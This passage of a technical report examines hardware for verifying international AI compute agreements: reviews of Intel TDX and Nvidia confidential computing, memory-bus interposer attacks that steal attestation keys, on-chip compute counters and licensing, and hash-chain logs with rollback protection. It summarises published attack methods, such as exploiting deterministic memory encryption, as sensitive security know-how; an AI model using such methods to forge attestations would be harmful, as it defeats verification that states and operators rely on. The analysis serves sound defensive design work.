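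They also found a weakness in how the driver sends commands to the GSP. The two encrypt the contents of their messages but not most of the information used to queue them, so a malicious host could alter that information to repeat, reorder or drop commands. This may be a modest risk for a customer who mainly wants to keep data secret, but if a verification module kept a log based on these commands, dropped or repeated ones could make the log wrong.

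Confidential mode requires a protected virtual machine on the CPU, using TDX or SEV. That virtual machine can configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it can also undermine the GPU's protection. The trusted computing base therefore includes the CPU and its isolated mode, as well as Nvidia's processors and firmware. Gu and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU's package, because that would be difficult and might destroy the chip. But a government that owns thousands of GPUs could accept losing some in the attempt.

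### What reviewers found in TDX

TDX has had more published review than most isolated modes, and reviewers found serious flaws each time. Intel first ran two rounds of bug hunting, in which invited hackers attacked a simulation of it for several months. Aktas and colleagues, security engineers at Google, then reviewed version 1.0 for nine months before its release. They identified 81 potential ways to attack it, which led to 10 confirmed security flaws and five changes to strengthen the design.

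The most serious flaw was in the signed start-up code, which handled interrupts incorrectly when it returned control to untrusted software. An attacker could use the error to run their own code with the start-up code's privileges, which would have compromised TDX and every virtual machine it protected. Intel rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, SecurityWeek reported. The reviewers also noticed that all of Intel's signed start-up modules run with the same privileges, so a flaw in a module unrelated to TDX could still break TDX.

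Intel fixed the flaws before the production release of the processors and later published the source code that Google had reviewed. But Google had no access to the hardware design, the microcode or the source code of MCHECK, which Intel delivers in encrypted form. The reviewers also had no test machines and did not review the SGX enclave that signs reports. They acknowledge that parts of their conclusions rest on trust.

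Microsoft and Intel then reviewed version 1.5 together and described at least six vulnerabilities. Google examined the same version in the second and third quarters of 2025. This time the team had a computer that could run TDX, so it could test attacks as well as read code, and it used Google's Gemini model to help with the analysis. Swidowski and colleagues found one vulnerability that let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely, and four that leaked the TDX module's confidential memory. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that Google also flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

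The flaws were in the latest production release at the time, even though Microsoft and Intel had already examined version 1.5. Intel has fixed the five vulnerabilities, and Google saw no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. The reviews suggest that a single inspection of a module this size is unlikely to find every flaw. The reviewers also had advantages that a rival state might not get, including Intel's documentation and help from its engineers. Even so, the second Google team didn't get MCHECK's source code and didn't cover attacks that leak memory access patterns.

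### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, three groups of attacks showed that someone with physical access to a server could break these isolated modes without finding a bug in the code. The attacker puts a small circuit, an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, but recent server processors do so deterministically. In simplified form, the encryption is

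C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, with T = E₂(address),

where P is the data, C is what goes to memory, E₁ and E₂ are encryption with two secret keys, and ⊕ is exclusive-or. T depends only on the address, so the same data at the same address always gives the same C. An attacker who can't decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this to steal Intel's attestation keys. To make a signature, the software multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by a secret random number k. It processes k a few bits at a time and looks up each group in a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted table entries and learned k by matching the later lookups to them. From k they could work out the private key, as in TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK.

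The attack needed only one signature to steal the key. It worked on Intel servers that had all security updates and that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted. With the key, the researchers could sign reports for software that ran without protection.

The attack also extends to Nvidia's confidential computing. In one system that combined Nvidia's protection with TDX, the attack used a GPU attestation from a different computer as if it were the system's own, and ran GPU workloads without any protection while passing the checks. Nvidia's keys stayed secret, but the fake CPU report could be used to certify a GPU in another computer. An attestation for an AI agreement would have to tie the report firmly to the chip that did the work.

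The equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for this kind of setup. Another attack, Battering RAM, uses a device that costs about $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). The device behaves normally while the computer starts and passes its checks, then makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, so the attacker can read or replace protected data. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop the attack, says that data center maintenance staff, for example, could carry it out without leaving a trace. Intel confirms that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, can expose SGX attestation keys.

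The attacks cover several generations of servers. WireTap and Battering RAM target older DDR4 memory. For the newest attack, Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, which use DDR5. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from protected virtual machines on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

The manufacturers don't consider this a failure of their products, since they never promised full protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a repair would need new hardware. Older SGX processors for PCs resisted this kind of attack because their encryption changed with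 every write. Server processors use weaker encryption so that they can protect up to 1 TB of memory, compared with 512 MB in the older design.

*TEE Anchor* also points out that machines in a tightly guarded data center are harder to attack this way. This helps protect a cloud company's customers, who worry about outsiders or a few dishonest employees. Under an AI agreement, though, the people guarding the data center may themselves want to forge reports, so the guards wouldn't help unless the inspecting state also had some control over the site.

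A better defense is to keep the module's keys and working data on the chip. Security blocks such as Earl Grey and Caliptra already run from their own SRAM. An optional Keystone feature, which takes 50 lines of code in the monitor, runs an enclave from up to 2 MB of on-chip memory. Test programs that fit in 1 MB ran at about normal speed, and programs that count and sign are probably small enough to fit. A long log probably would not fit, so the module would have to store it outside the chip and detect whether an operator had altered it or replaced it with an old copy.

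## Compute accounting: counting an AI chip's work

The size of a compute-accounting function depends on what the module must count under an agreement and how much the inspecting state trusts the counting circuits.

### What an agreement could count

Most rules on AI compute use floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement could instead use processing speed, in FLOP per second, or total processing performance, which also accounts for the bit length of the numbers. Both describe a chip's capacity, so a state could check limits on them by counting chips, but checking a limit on total FLOP requires a record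 of use.

A module could measure several things to produce that record:

| Quantity | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles or chip-hours | How long the chip ran | Hides how much work each cycle did |
| Operations | How much arithmetic the chip did | Needs sensors inside the compute die |
| Memory or network traffic | How much data moved, and between which chips | Shows little about the arithmetic |
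| Power | How hard the chip worked | Can't separate AI training from other heavy computing |
| Total per training run | The work behind one model | Requires tracking data between chips |

Converting between chip time and operations requires an assumption about the chip's speed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second for Nvidia's H100. At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days, or 317 chips running for a year. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the same chip on 8-bit integers. An inspector with only a cycle count would have to assume the chip's highest speed, which would overstate the work of most honest operators.

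### Who has proposed it

Shavit's paper is an early, detailed plan for verifying limits on training compute. At random moments, the chip's firmware records a hash of the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. The owner later has to produce a training record that explains the hashes, and the inspector calculates the total compute from that record, so the chip doesn't need to count operations.

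Inspectors would examine only a sample of chips. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, and wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 chips, that takes about 770 inspections a year if the limit is near 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 24,300 if it is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what GPT-3 took to train. The 90% chance applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation.

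*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes direct counting. A regulator signs a small license file that names one chip and grants it an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last nearly eight days at an assumed 1.5 GHz. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs and stops at zero. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track usage time closely.

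The think tank CNAS (2024) had already proposed the general idea of building policy mechanisms into chips. Ansari describes an analysis in which the research organization RAND pointed out that the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power. A manufacturer could adapt these counters.

A more ambitious line of work began with the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which called for a processor on each AI device that checks compliance with rules. Bypassing the processor should ruin the device, and policymakers should be able to change the rules without new hardware. The UK research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report on the idea, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and *International Security Applications of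 Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the use of FlexHEG between states. The technical part, by Petrie and Aarne, describes two main components: a guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip, and a secure enclosure that reveals or responds to physical tampering.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading the counting over thousands of small blocks inside the AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as routing data, and stops it when the block's allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

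This proposal is one of the few with a stated size. The largest part of each block is a circuit of about 9,000 gates that checks the license's signature, so Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But they would contain about 90 million gates, or 40 times the logic in OpenTitan's Earl Grey. An inspector could study one block closely and check that the rest match it, but would also have to confirm that each block controls something the chip can't work without.

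The blocks hold no private key, so an attacker has no key to steal, but the blocks also can't sign a report. The party that issues the licenses would know how much work it had allowed but not how much the chip had done. That may be enough for an agreement that sets a cap.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas with no working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it. Petrie and Aarne expect AI chips with new built-in hardware to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. They mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power from outside the chip.

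### From the sensor to the signature

In a reporting design, a count goes through five steps, and a dishonest operator or chipmaker could interfere with each of them.

A sensing circuit in the compute die sends a signal each time an event occurs, such as a clock tick or a completed batch of multiplications. The chip's designer could leave some arithmetic units unconnected to this circuit. An operator could also look for workloads that use only uncounted parts of the chip, an attack that Petrie lists for the off-switch blocks. Ansari considers existing performance counters the weakest option against a determined cheat, because firmware can access them and they were built for debugging.

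If the sensor and the module are on the same die, the sensor can send its readings over a few wires, which an attacker would need advanced tools to alter. If they are on separate chips, an operator could tap the circuit board and drop, repeat or change readings, much as with a TPM. Each reading would then need a sequence number and a check value made with a secret key. The sensor would have to hold that key too, so it would need some of the same protection as the module.

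The module adds each reading to a running total. In Petrie's licensing design, an operator who cuts the power loses the rest of the allowance, and so has no reason to do it. In a design that only reports the total, cutting the power could erase evidence, so the module would need protected storage for the total, or at least a permanent count of restarts.

The total must also never overflow and return to zero. A chip running at 1.5 GHz for five years goes through about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ cycles, which fits in 58 bits. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in that time, which takes 78 bits. A standard 64-bit counter can therefore count every cycle, but it can count the operations only in batches.

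A module that counts a chip's work can either enforce a limit or report the total. To enforce a limit, the module halts the chip when the total reaches the allowance, but an operator might disable the halting circuit or save up licenses before leaving the agreement. A module that only reports doesn't halt the chip, and the operator could fail to send the report, so the agreement would have to treat a missing report as a possible violation.

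**Signing.** The module signs the total together with its identity and a fresh random number from the verifier, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report. As with the measurements Caliptra signs, a valid signature doesn't show that the underlying figures are correct.

### The size of a simple counter

Timers are the closest measured equivalent to these counters, since a timer is a counter with comparison logic and a bus connection. The general-purpose timer in OpenTitan's synthesis report of 2 May 2024 takes 3.4 kGE. Sixteen counters of that size would take about 54 kGE, which is 2.4% of Earl Grey's logic, or 3.3% of the 1.64 million gates that Microsoft reports for Caliptra 2.1.

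Sending sixteen 64-bit counts a thousand times a second takes about 1 megabit per second, so a simple serial link is fast enough. One of Earl Grey's serial hosts, the block that runs such a link, takes 45.3 kGE. Adding Earl Grey's 113.0 kGE AES block to protect the readings brings the increment to about 213 kGE.

The table gives estimates for different numbers, widths and duplication of counters. The estimates are based on Earl Grey's blocks and on the assumption that a 96-bit counter takes 1.5 times the area of a 64-bit one.

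| Counters | Counters alone (kGE) | With link and AES (kGE) | Share of Earl Grey's logic | Share of Caliptra 2.1's gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 64-bit | 54 | 213 | 9% | 13% |
| 16, 96-bit | 82 | 240 | 11% | 15% |
| 16, 64-bit, duplicated | 109 | 267 | 12% | 16% |
| 16, each like the always-on timer | 158 | 317 | 14% | 19% |
| 192, 64-bit | 653 | 811 | 36% | 49% |
| 192, 64-bit, duplicated | 1,306 | 1,464 | 65% | 89% |

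The always-on timer is a larger Earl Grey block (9.9 kGE). It runs on its own slow clock, so part of its area is probably used to pass values between clocks, which counters in a compute die would also need to do. The 192 counters correspond to one per streaming multiprocessor (the repeated unit that does the arithmetic) in Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The larger figures are probably too high. A bare 64-bit counter needs 64 flip-flops, or about 0.36 kGE at the 45-nanometer ratio, plus a similar amount of logic to add to the count. At about 0.7 kGE each, 192 bare counters would take about 135 kGE, and they could share one connection to the module. Duplication makes sense for a few counters near the end of the path, but duplicating every sensor protects only against faults and tampering, not against a dishonest designer, who could build both copies wrong.

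The link could need more gates than the table suggests. If it crosses a circuit board, both ends need a serial interface and an encryption engine, which doubles that part to about 317 kGE. But the base may already include one of the engines, and a module on the same die as the sensor might need neither engines nor serial interfaces. The simple counter could then add as little as 54 kGE.

Published sizes for small security circuits need checking, too. Petrie's paper on off-switches gives 20 µm² for an AES core resistant to side-channel attacks in a 40-nanometer process. That area fits only 25 NAND gates in Nangate's 45-nanometer library, so the figure is almost certainly a mistake.

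The firmware for a simple counter is probably small. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept for the licensing design in three months and a sturdier version in six, without changing the hardware.

### Adding up a training run

Counts from individual chips don't show how much compute went into one model. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to spend 80% of a data center's compute on running models and 20% on training, but actually uses all of it to train one large model. The developer could also describe successive stages of a single training run as unrelated projects.

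Their solution is to put part of the guarantee system on the path that all data takes into and out of the AI chip. This component, which they call an interlock, keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data. It works as follows:

1. Each AI chip turns off and on again, which erases any earlier results from its memory. Its interlock picks a new random identity and sets its own count to zero.
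2. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its log. For entries it already has, it keeps the higher count.

The total for the data is then

F = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where each c is the highest count received from one source. The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A keeps its own 2,000, adds 1,000 for B, and gets the correct total of 3,000.

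An operator could try to launder compute by importing the results of another run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock record a hash of all outside data, so an auditor can later confirm where it came from. Alternatively, the system could accept only data that existed some months earlier. If it stopped every run at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

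Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of a million sources would take about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips exchange but very large for a security block. At the density of Earl Grey's main memory, 30 MB would take about 166 million GE, or 40 times the counted area of the whole chip. A log for 10,000 chips would take about 280 KB, or roughly 1,550 kGE. For larger clusters, the module would have to store the log in outside memory, or intermediate devices would have to summarize groups of chips.

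The interlocks also need to recognize each other's messages, so that an operator can't strip the log from the data. Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting and authenticating the traffic, and estimate that protecting all 900 GB/s of an H100's fast links to neighboring chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

Dedicated circuits would be more efficient but still large. If a copy of Earl Grey's AES block ran at 1 GHz and completed one of the 14 rounds of AES-256 per cycle, which is probably faster than the real block, it would encrypt about 1.1 GB/s. Encrypting 900 GB/s would therefore take nearly 800 copies, or about 89 million GE. Encrypting only the 128 GB/s connection toward the wider network would take 112 copies, or about 12.7 million GE. Blocks without side-channel protection would be smaller, but the interlock would still probably be several times the size of Earl Grey.

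Petrie and Aarne suggest using the network card as the interlock, since modern cards already encrypt data at up to 100 GB/s and operators can replace them. This would add little new hardware, but the inspecting state would have to trust the network card as well.

The interlock can identify which chips worked together, but it can't count their operations. Petrie and Aarne assume it gets a reliable local count from performance counters, the programs sent to the chip, or power use. The method therefore depends on the same sensors as the simple counter.

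### Classifying or rechecking the work

An agreement might treat training differently from other uses, which would require the module to recognize what the chip is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model types, using data such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. But those tests took place in cooperative cloud environments, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their workloads.

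Petrie and Aarne note that an operator who doesn't fear detection could adjust a forbidden workload until the classifier accepted it. Secrecy would make this harder, but rival states are unlikely to accept a secret classifier, and one of them might steal it anyway. Another option is to keep old usage records and run improved classifiers on them, which could catch cheating that earlier versions missed.

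A classifier needs memory for its inputs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an AI chip runs about ten programs (kernels) per second and that describing each takes about 1 KB. At that rate, the descriptions would fill Earl Grey's main memory in 13 seconds. As a rough estimate, adding a second copy of Earl Grey's processor and 1 MiB of memory would take about 6,200 kGE, 1.5 times the counted area of the whole chip. Only about 330 kGE of that is logic, so the area would grow much faster than the inspection work.

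The classifier's code may be harder to inspect than the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a large language model could review the records on the device. A reviewer can't read such a model to see what it would miss, and even a small one would need far more memory than a security block has. If the model ran on the AI chip it was monitoring, the module would depend on that chip to run the model correctly.

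Alternatively, the developer could declare every operation and the module could recompute a random part of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck one streaming multiprocessor, which would take about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power. If a Blackwell chip had the H100's 80 billion transistors, 1/192 of it would be about 417 million transistors, or 104 million GE at four transistors per gate. That is 46 times the logic in Earl Grey, and it is probably an underestimate because Blackwell chips are larger than the H100.

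Sampling could greatly reduce the rechecking work. If an operator falsified 1% of the declared operations, 459 random rechecks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Each recheck could also cover only part of an operation. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, but recomputing one number in the result takes only about 8,200, which Earl Grey's small processor might manage.

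It is harder to give the module a reliable copy of the inputs while the AI chip keeps running. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could create loopholes, and that hidden internal state in the AI chip would make checking difficult. The results must also be reproducible. Shavit expects that retraining a model wouldn't reproduce it exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is one paper that addresses reproducibility for inference.

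Rechecking also confirms only that the declared work took place. An operator could declare a small job, perform it correctly, and use the rest of the chip's time for undeclared work. To catch this, the module would have to compare the declared work with the chip's clock cycles or power use, which again requires a trustworthy sensor.

A module with this much software would need updates, and under ordinary secure boot the maker alone would approve them. Petrie and Aarne propose that the module accept an update only if enough of the agreement's parties have signed it, for example two of three. This would prevent any one state from changing the rules alone, but each state would have to review the classifier or checking code for each update.

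### The sensors are part of the trusted computing base

The 54 kGE estimate covers the counters but not the circuits that determine what they count. If a counter records completed multiplications, the inspecting state has to trust that the signal marking each one as complete is accurate, that the firmware configures the counter correctly, and that every arithmetic unit has a counter. The last is the hardest to verify because it concerns the whole compute die. To guard against uncounted paths, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's physical layout, and taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

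AI chips consist largely of repeated units, so an inspector could study one streaming multiprocessor in detail and check that the others match it. But by the estimate above, even one multiprocessor could contain around 100 million GE, almost 2,000 times the area of the 16 counters. So although the counters add only 2% or 3% to the module's size, they could multiply the amount of circuitry that someone has to inspect.

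Shavit notes in a footnote that the chipmaker could collude with the chip's owner and sign firmware that disables the logging. The same could happen with firmware that reads counters. Shavit's main safeguard, inspecting chips afterward for physical tampering, wouldn't reveal this, because nobody would have physically tampered with the chip.

The designer can reduce this dependence by giving the module its own clock to record how long the AI chip is powered on. The verifier could then multiply that time by the chip's top speed, and the state would have to trust only the module, the power signal and the stated top speed. The result would be an upper limit on the work done, far above the actual amount if the developer's chips often sat idle. Petrie also suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks, so that an attacker would have to alter all of them consistently.

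Inspectors can check a chip's reported work from outside the die by measuring its power draw, possibly with a sensor that the inspecting state supplies. Petrie and Aarne consider power draw hard to falsify without physical modification. A Blackwell chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a chip that reported almost no work while drawing close to that much would be easy to spot. Small discrepancies would be much harder to detect, since different workloads use different amounts of power per operation. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

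## Logging: a tamper-evident record

A running total shows how much work an AI chip has done, but not when it did the work, which firmware was running or how often the chip restarted. A log can record these details. In the smallest design, the operator stores the log on ordinary disks, and the module keeps only enough data to expose any change to it.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method that prevents an attacker who captures a machine from reading log entries made before the capture, or from altering or destroying them undetected. Under an AI agreement, the operator would control the storage from the start.

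### A hash chain with three records

The module starts from a fixed value, h₀. For each new record it computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The latest value is the chain head, which takes 32 bytes however long the log is. The module keeps the head and the number of records. When an inspector asks for a report, it signs both, together with a fresh random number from the inspector. The operator then hands over the records, and the inspector recomputes the chain and compares the result with the signed head.

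A toy hash function makes the steps easy to follow. Suppose H multiplies the previous head by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits, starting from 0. The records 12, 30 and 45 give the heads 12, 14 and 43, so the module signs a head of 43 and a count of 3. The operator could then hand over any of these:

| Records handed over | Heads the inspector computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 30, 45 | 12, 14, 43 | Matches |
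| 12, 20, 45 (second altered) | 12, 04, 73 | Wrong head |
| 12, 45 (second deleted) | 12, 29 | Wrong head and count |
| 12, 30 (last deleted) | 12, 14 | Wrong head and count |
| 12, 45, 30 (order changed) | 12, 29, 33 | Wrong head |

An operator could beat the toy function by changing the second record to 20 and the third to 15, which gives 43 again. With SHA-256, finding two logs with the same head would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

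The operator can still delete the whole log. The inspector would then know that records were missing but not what they contained, so an agreement would have to treat a missing log like a missing report.

### Measurement registers in TPMs

TPMs already contain hash chains. During normal use, the host can't write a value directly into a TPM's measurement registers, which are called platform configuration registers. It can only "extend" a register. The TPM then joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes them and stores the result. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), this allows the TPM to accumulate an indefinite number of measurements in a small amount of memory. The host keeps the list of individual measurements, and a verifier checks the list against the register.

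The chain of measurements resets whenever the computer restarts, because it is meant to describe the software running now. An operator could therefore erase it by restarting the machine.

Other parts of a TPM do survive a restart. *NV Indexes* describes a 64-bit counter in the TPM's non-volatile memory that can only go up. A new counter starts from the highest value that any counter on that TPM has ever reached, so deleting a counter and recreating it doesn't set it back. TPM 2.0 also lets the host extend a value in non-volatile memory just as it extends a register, which is almost exactly what a log needs. A verification module would differ mainly in where its records come from, since a TPM accepts whatever the host sends.

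### Preventing a return to an old log

A module without its own non-volatile memory has to save its head somewhere else, usually in storage that the operator controls. The module can add a check value made with a secret key, so that the operator can't forge a head. But the operator can still replace the stored head with an earlier one, which passes the check because it is authentic. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) calls this a rollback attack.

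Suppose the module makes one record a minute, and the operator copies its storage at record 500. The operator runs a forbidden job for a day, which takes the log to record 1,940, then cuts the power and restores the copy. The module restarts from record 500, and the chain has no record of the job.

To prevent this, the module needs a counter that can't decrease, in memory that the operator can't overwrite. It saves the count with the head and rejects any saved head whose count is too low.

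The head and the counter are then in different places, and the power could fail between the two updates. One solution is to save the new head before advancing the counter. At start-up, the module accepts a head that is one step ahead of the counter and advances the counter to match. The module must not sign a report on the new head until the counter has advanced. Otherwise, the operator could obtain a signed report, cut the power and make the module write a different record with the same number.

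The counter could be in several places:

- **The module's own flash.** The module can save the count and the head together as one entry, which avoids the problem of two updates.
- **Fuses.** Nobody can unburn a fuse, but each step uses one up. OpenTitan gives Earl Grey 2 KiB of fuses, or 16,384 bits. A counter that advanced every minute would use all of them in about 11 days. One step a day would take 1,826 fuses over five years, but an operator could then roll the log back by up to a day.
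- **Another device.** *CRISP* (2024) considers the counters in Intel's SGX impractical and those in TPMs slow and short-lived, and prefers a protected block with its own counter in eMMC storage chips. The inspecting state would then have to trust the storage chip too.
- **The inspecting state.** If the module regularly sends out signed heads, the operator can't return to any point before the last one sent.

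Counter speed matters little for a log that needs one step a minute. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured only 13 steps a second from SGX's counters, which is still 780 times the rate needed.

Sending out the log heads takes the least hardware, but the recipient must be independent of the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes but relies on Amazon to run the service, a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Two rival states could each keep every head they receive and compare them.

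### The hardware increment

Existing roots of trust can hash and sign. In Earl Grey, the HMAC block can compute the hash chain even though it is unhardened, because the operator already knows the records, and OTBN can help produce the signatures. Logging therefore mostly adds non-volatile storage.

In OpenTitan's synthesis report of 2 May 2024, the flash controller takes 91.5 kGE of logic and the fuse controller 118.2 kGE. These figures give the following estimates for different bases:

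| Base | What logging adds | Added logic (kGE) |
|---|---|---|
| Earl Grey | Nothing; the head uses existing flash | 0 |
| Caliptra 2.1 subsystem | Counter in existing fuses; the host stores the head | About 0 |
| Caliptra 1 | Fuse controller; the host stores the head | 118 |
| Block with no storage of its own | Flash and fuse controllers | 210 |

The last figure is about 9% of Earl Grey's logic and 13% of the gates that Microsoft reports for Caliptra 2.1. The fuses would add another 285 kGE of macros if they were as large as Earl Grey's, and the flash array would add an unknown amount. A controller made only for logging could be smaller than OpenTitan's flash controller, which also scrambles data, loads secrets for the key manager and serves several other parts of the chip.

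Storage is harder to inspect than its gate count suggests. OpenTitan's *Flash Controller HWIP Technical Specification* divides the flash system into an open-source controller and two closed-source parts from the vendor, a wrapper and the flash module. The log's head would be stored in the closed-source portion, where a dishonest vendor could build in a secret command that restores an old page. An inspector who read all of OpenTitan's public code wouldn't find that command.

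Caliptra's scope is deliberately small, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the version 1.0 specification, leaves firmware updates and recovery to other devices. If the host kept the head in a separate flash chip, an operator could tamper with the wires to it, as with a discrete TPM, so both the check value and the counter would be necessary.

AI chips may eventually have better options. OpenTitan is developing a second generation of Earl Grey for newer manufacturing processes, which replaces flash and fuses with 2 MiB of resistive RAM.

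### How long the flash lasts

A module that saves its log head every minute writes 525,600 entries a year. OpenTitan's default flash page is 2 KB (256 words of 8 bytes), enough for 32 entries of 64 bytes. Each entry would hold the 32-byte head, an 8-byte count, and 24 bytes for a restart count and a check value.

Flash can't simply overwrite old data, because only erasing a page can turn a 0 back into a 1. The module would fill a page and later erase it, so it would need 525,600 ÷ 32 = 16,425 erases a year. STMicroelectronics' *How to use EEPROM emulation on STM32 MCUs* (2025) lists an endurance of 10,000 erases per page for nearly all the chips it covers. It also lists 1,000 for a few low-cost chips and 100,000 for special areas in two product lines. At one save a minute, the flash would last this long:

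| Erases per page | One page | 16 pages in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 days | 12 months |
| 10,000 | 7 months | 9.7 years |
| 100,000 | 6 years | 97 years |

Sixteen pages take 32 KB, about 3% of Earl Grey's 1 MiB of flash. STMicroelectronics' software also reserves 32 bytes of each page to record the page's status, which leaves room for 31 entries and cuts the 9.7 years to 9.4. The module needs at least two pages so that it always has a valid head while it erases one. The flash in Nuvoton's chips may have a different endurance.

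Saving the head of the chain less often reduces the wear. *EmLog* (2017) describes earlier logging systems that chain records into blocks and then chain the blocks. A module that did this could save the head once per block. With a block every ten minutes, the pages would last ten times as long, but a power cut could erase up to ten minutes of history.

An operator could cause such losses deliberately to hide work. If the module saved its head every 60 seconds, an operator who cut the power every 59 seconds would leave no trace of that work. The module should therefore save a restart entry before it does anything else. The inspector would then see more than 1,400 restarts a day, and could assume that each one hid up to a minute of work.

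Restarts can also wear out the flash. After a restart, STMicroelectronics' software erases pages that are already empty, in case a power cut interrupted the last erase. Ten thousand restarts, or about a week of restarting once a minute, could use up every spare page. A verification module could put off this erase until it needed the page, and the agreement could treat worn-out flash as a possible violation.

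### Firmware

Logging probably adds more work for firmware reviewers than for hardware inspectors. These line counts are estimates and assume that the base already has code for hashing, signing and controlling the flash:

| Part | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Record format and chain update | 100–200 |
| Saving the head and recovering from power loss | 300–600 |
| Retrieval command and signed report | 100–300 |
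| Key rotation | 100–300 |
| Restart entries, counters and error handling | 100–200 |
| Total | 700–1,600 |

Keystone's security monitor has 1,600 lines, and its feature for running enclaves from on-chip memory takes 50 lines. Neither does the same job as the logging code, so they support only the estimate's rough scale. At five instructions per line and three bytes per instruction, the logging code would take 10 to 24 KB, or 4% to 9% of Caliptra 2.1's instruction memory.

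Recovery from power loss is the largest item because power can fail at any moment. According to STMicroelectronics, an interrupted write leaves one line of flash in an unknown state, and an interrupted erase does the same to a whole page. Its software stores a short check value with each item and, if the newest copy is damaged, returns to the last valid one. It also marks each page with one of five states and repairs the sequence at start-up. OpenTitan warns that losing power during a write or erase may damage the flash module, so a module in an operator's hands might need a small energy reserve to finish the write or erase.

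Using such software unchanged could corrupt the log. Most versions store values of up to 32 bits, each with its own check value, so a 32-byte head would take eight separate writes. If the power failed after the fourth, all eight values would pass their checks, but half would be from the new head and half from the old one. The module therefore has to write the whole head under a single check value. STMicroelectronics' main file has 15 functions, ten of which read or write values. The module stores only one kind of entry, so it could drop eight of those ten.

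The retrieval command can be simple, because the operator already has the records. It takes the inspector's random number and returns the signed head and count.

Key rotation limits the damage if someone extracts a key. RPX's *Event auditing system*, a patent record, describes a log that derives each entry's key by hashing the previous key. If the machine erases the old key, a thief who takes the current one can't forge earlier entries. But in schemes where the machine and the verifier share these keys, the verifier could forge entries too, so the log would be no use in a dispute between states. A verification module could instead create a new signing key at intervals, sign its public half with the old key, and erase the old private half. A thief who took the current private key could still forge all entries from then on.

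### Features that make the log larger

Keeping the records inside the module would protect them from deletion but would take far more memory. One 64-byte record a minute comes to about 34 MB a year, 32 times Earl Grey's flash. If the records are stored outside, the size of the log hardly affects the size of the module.

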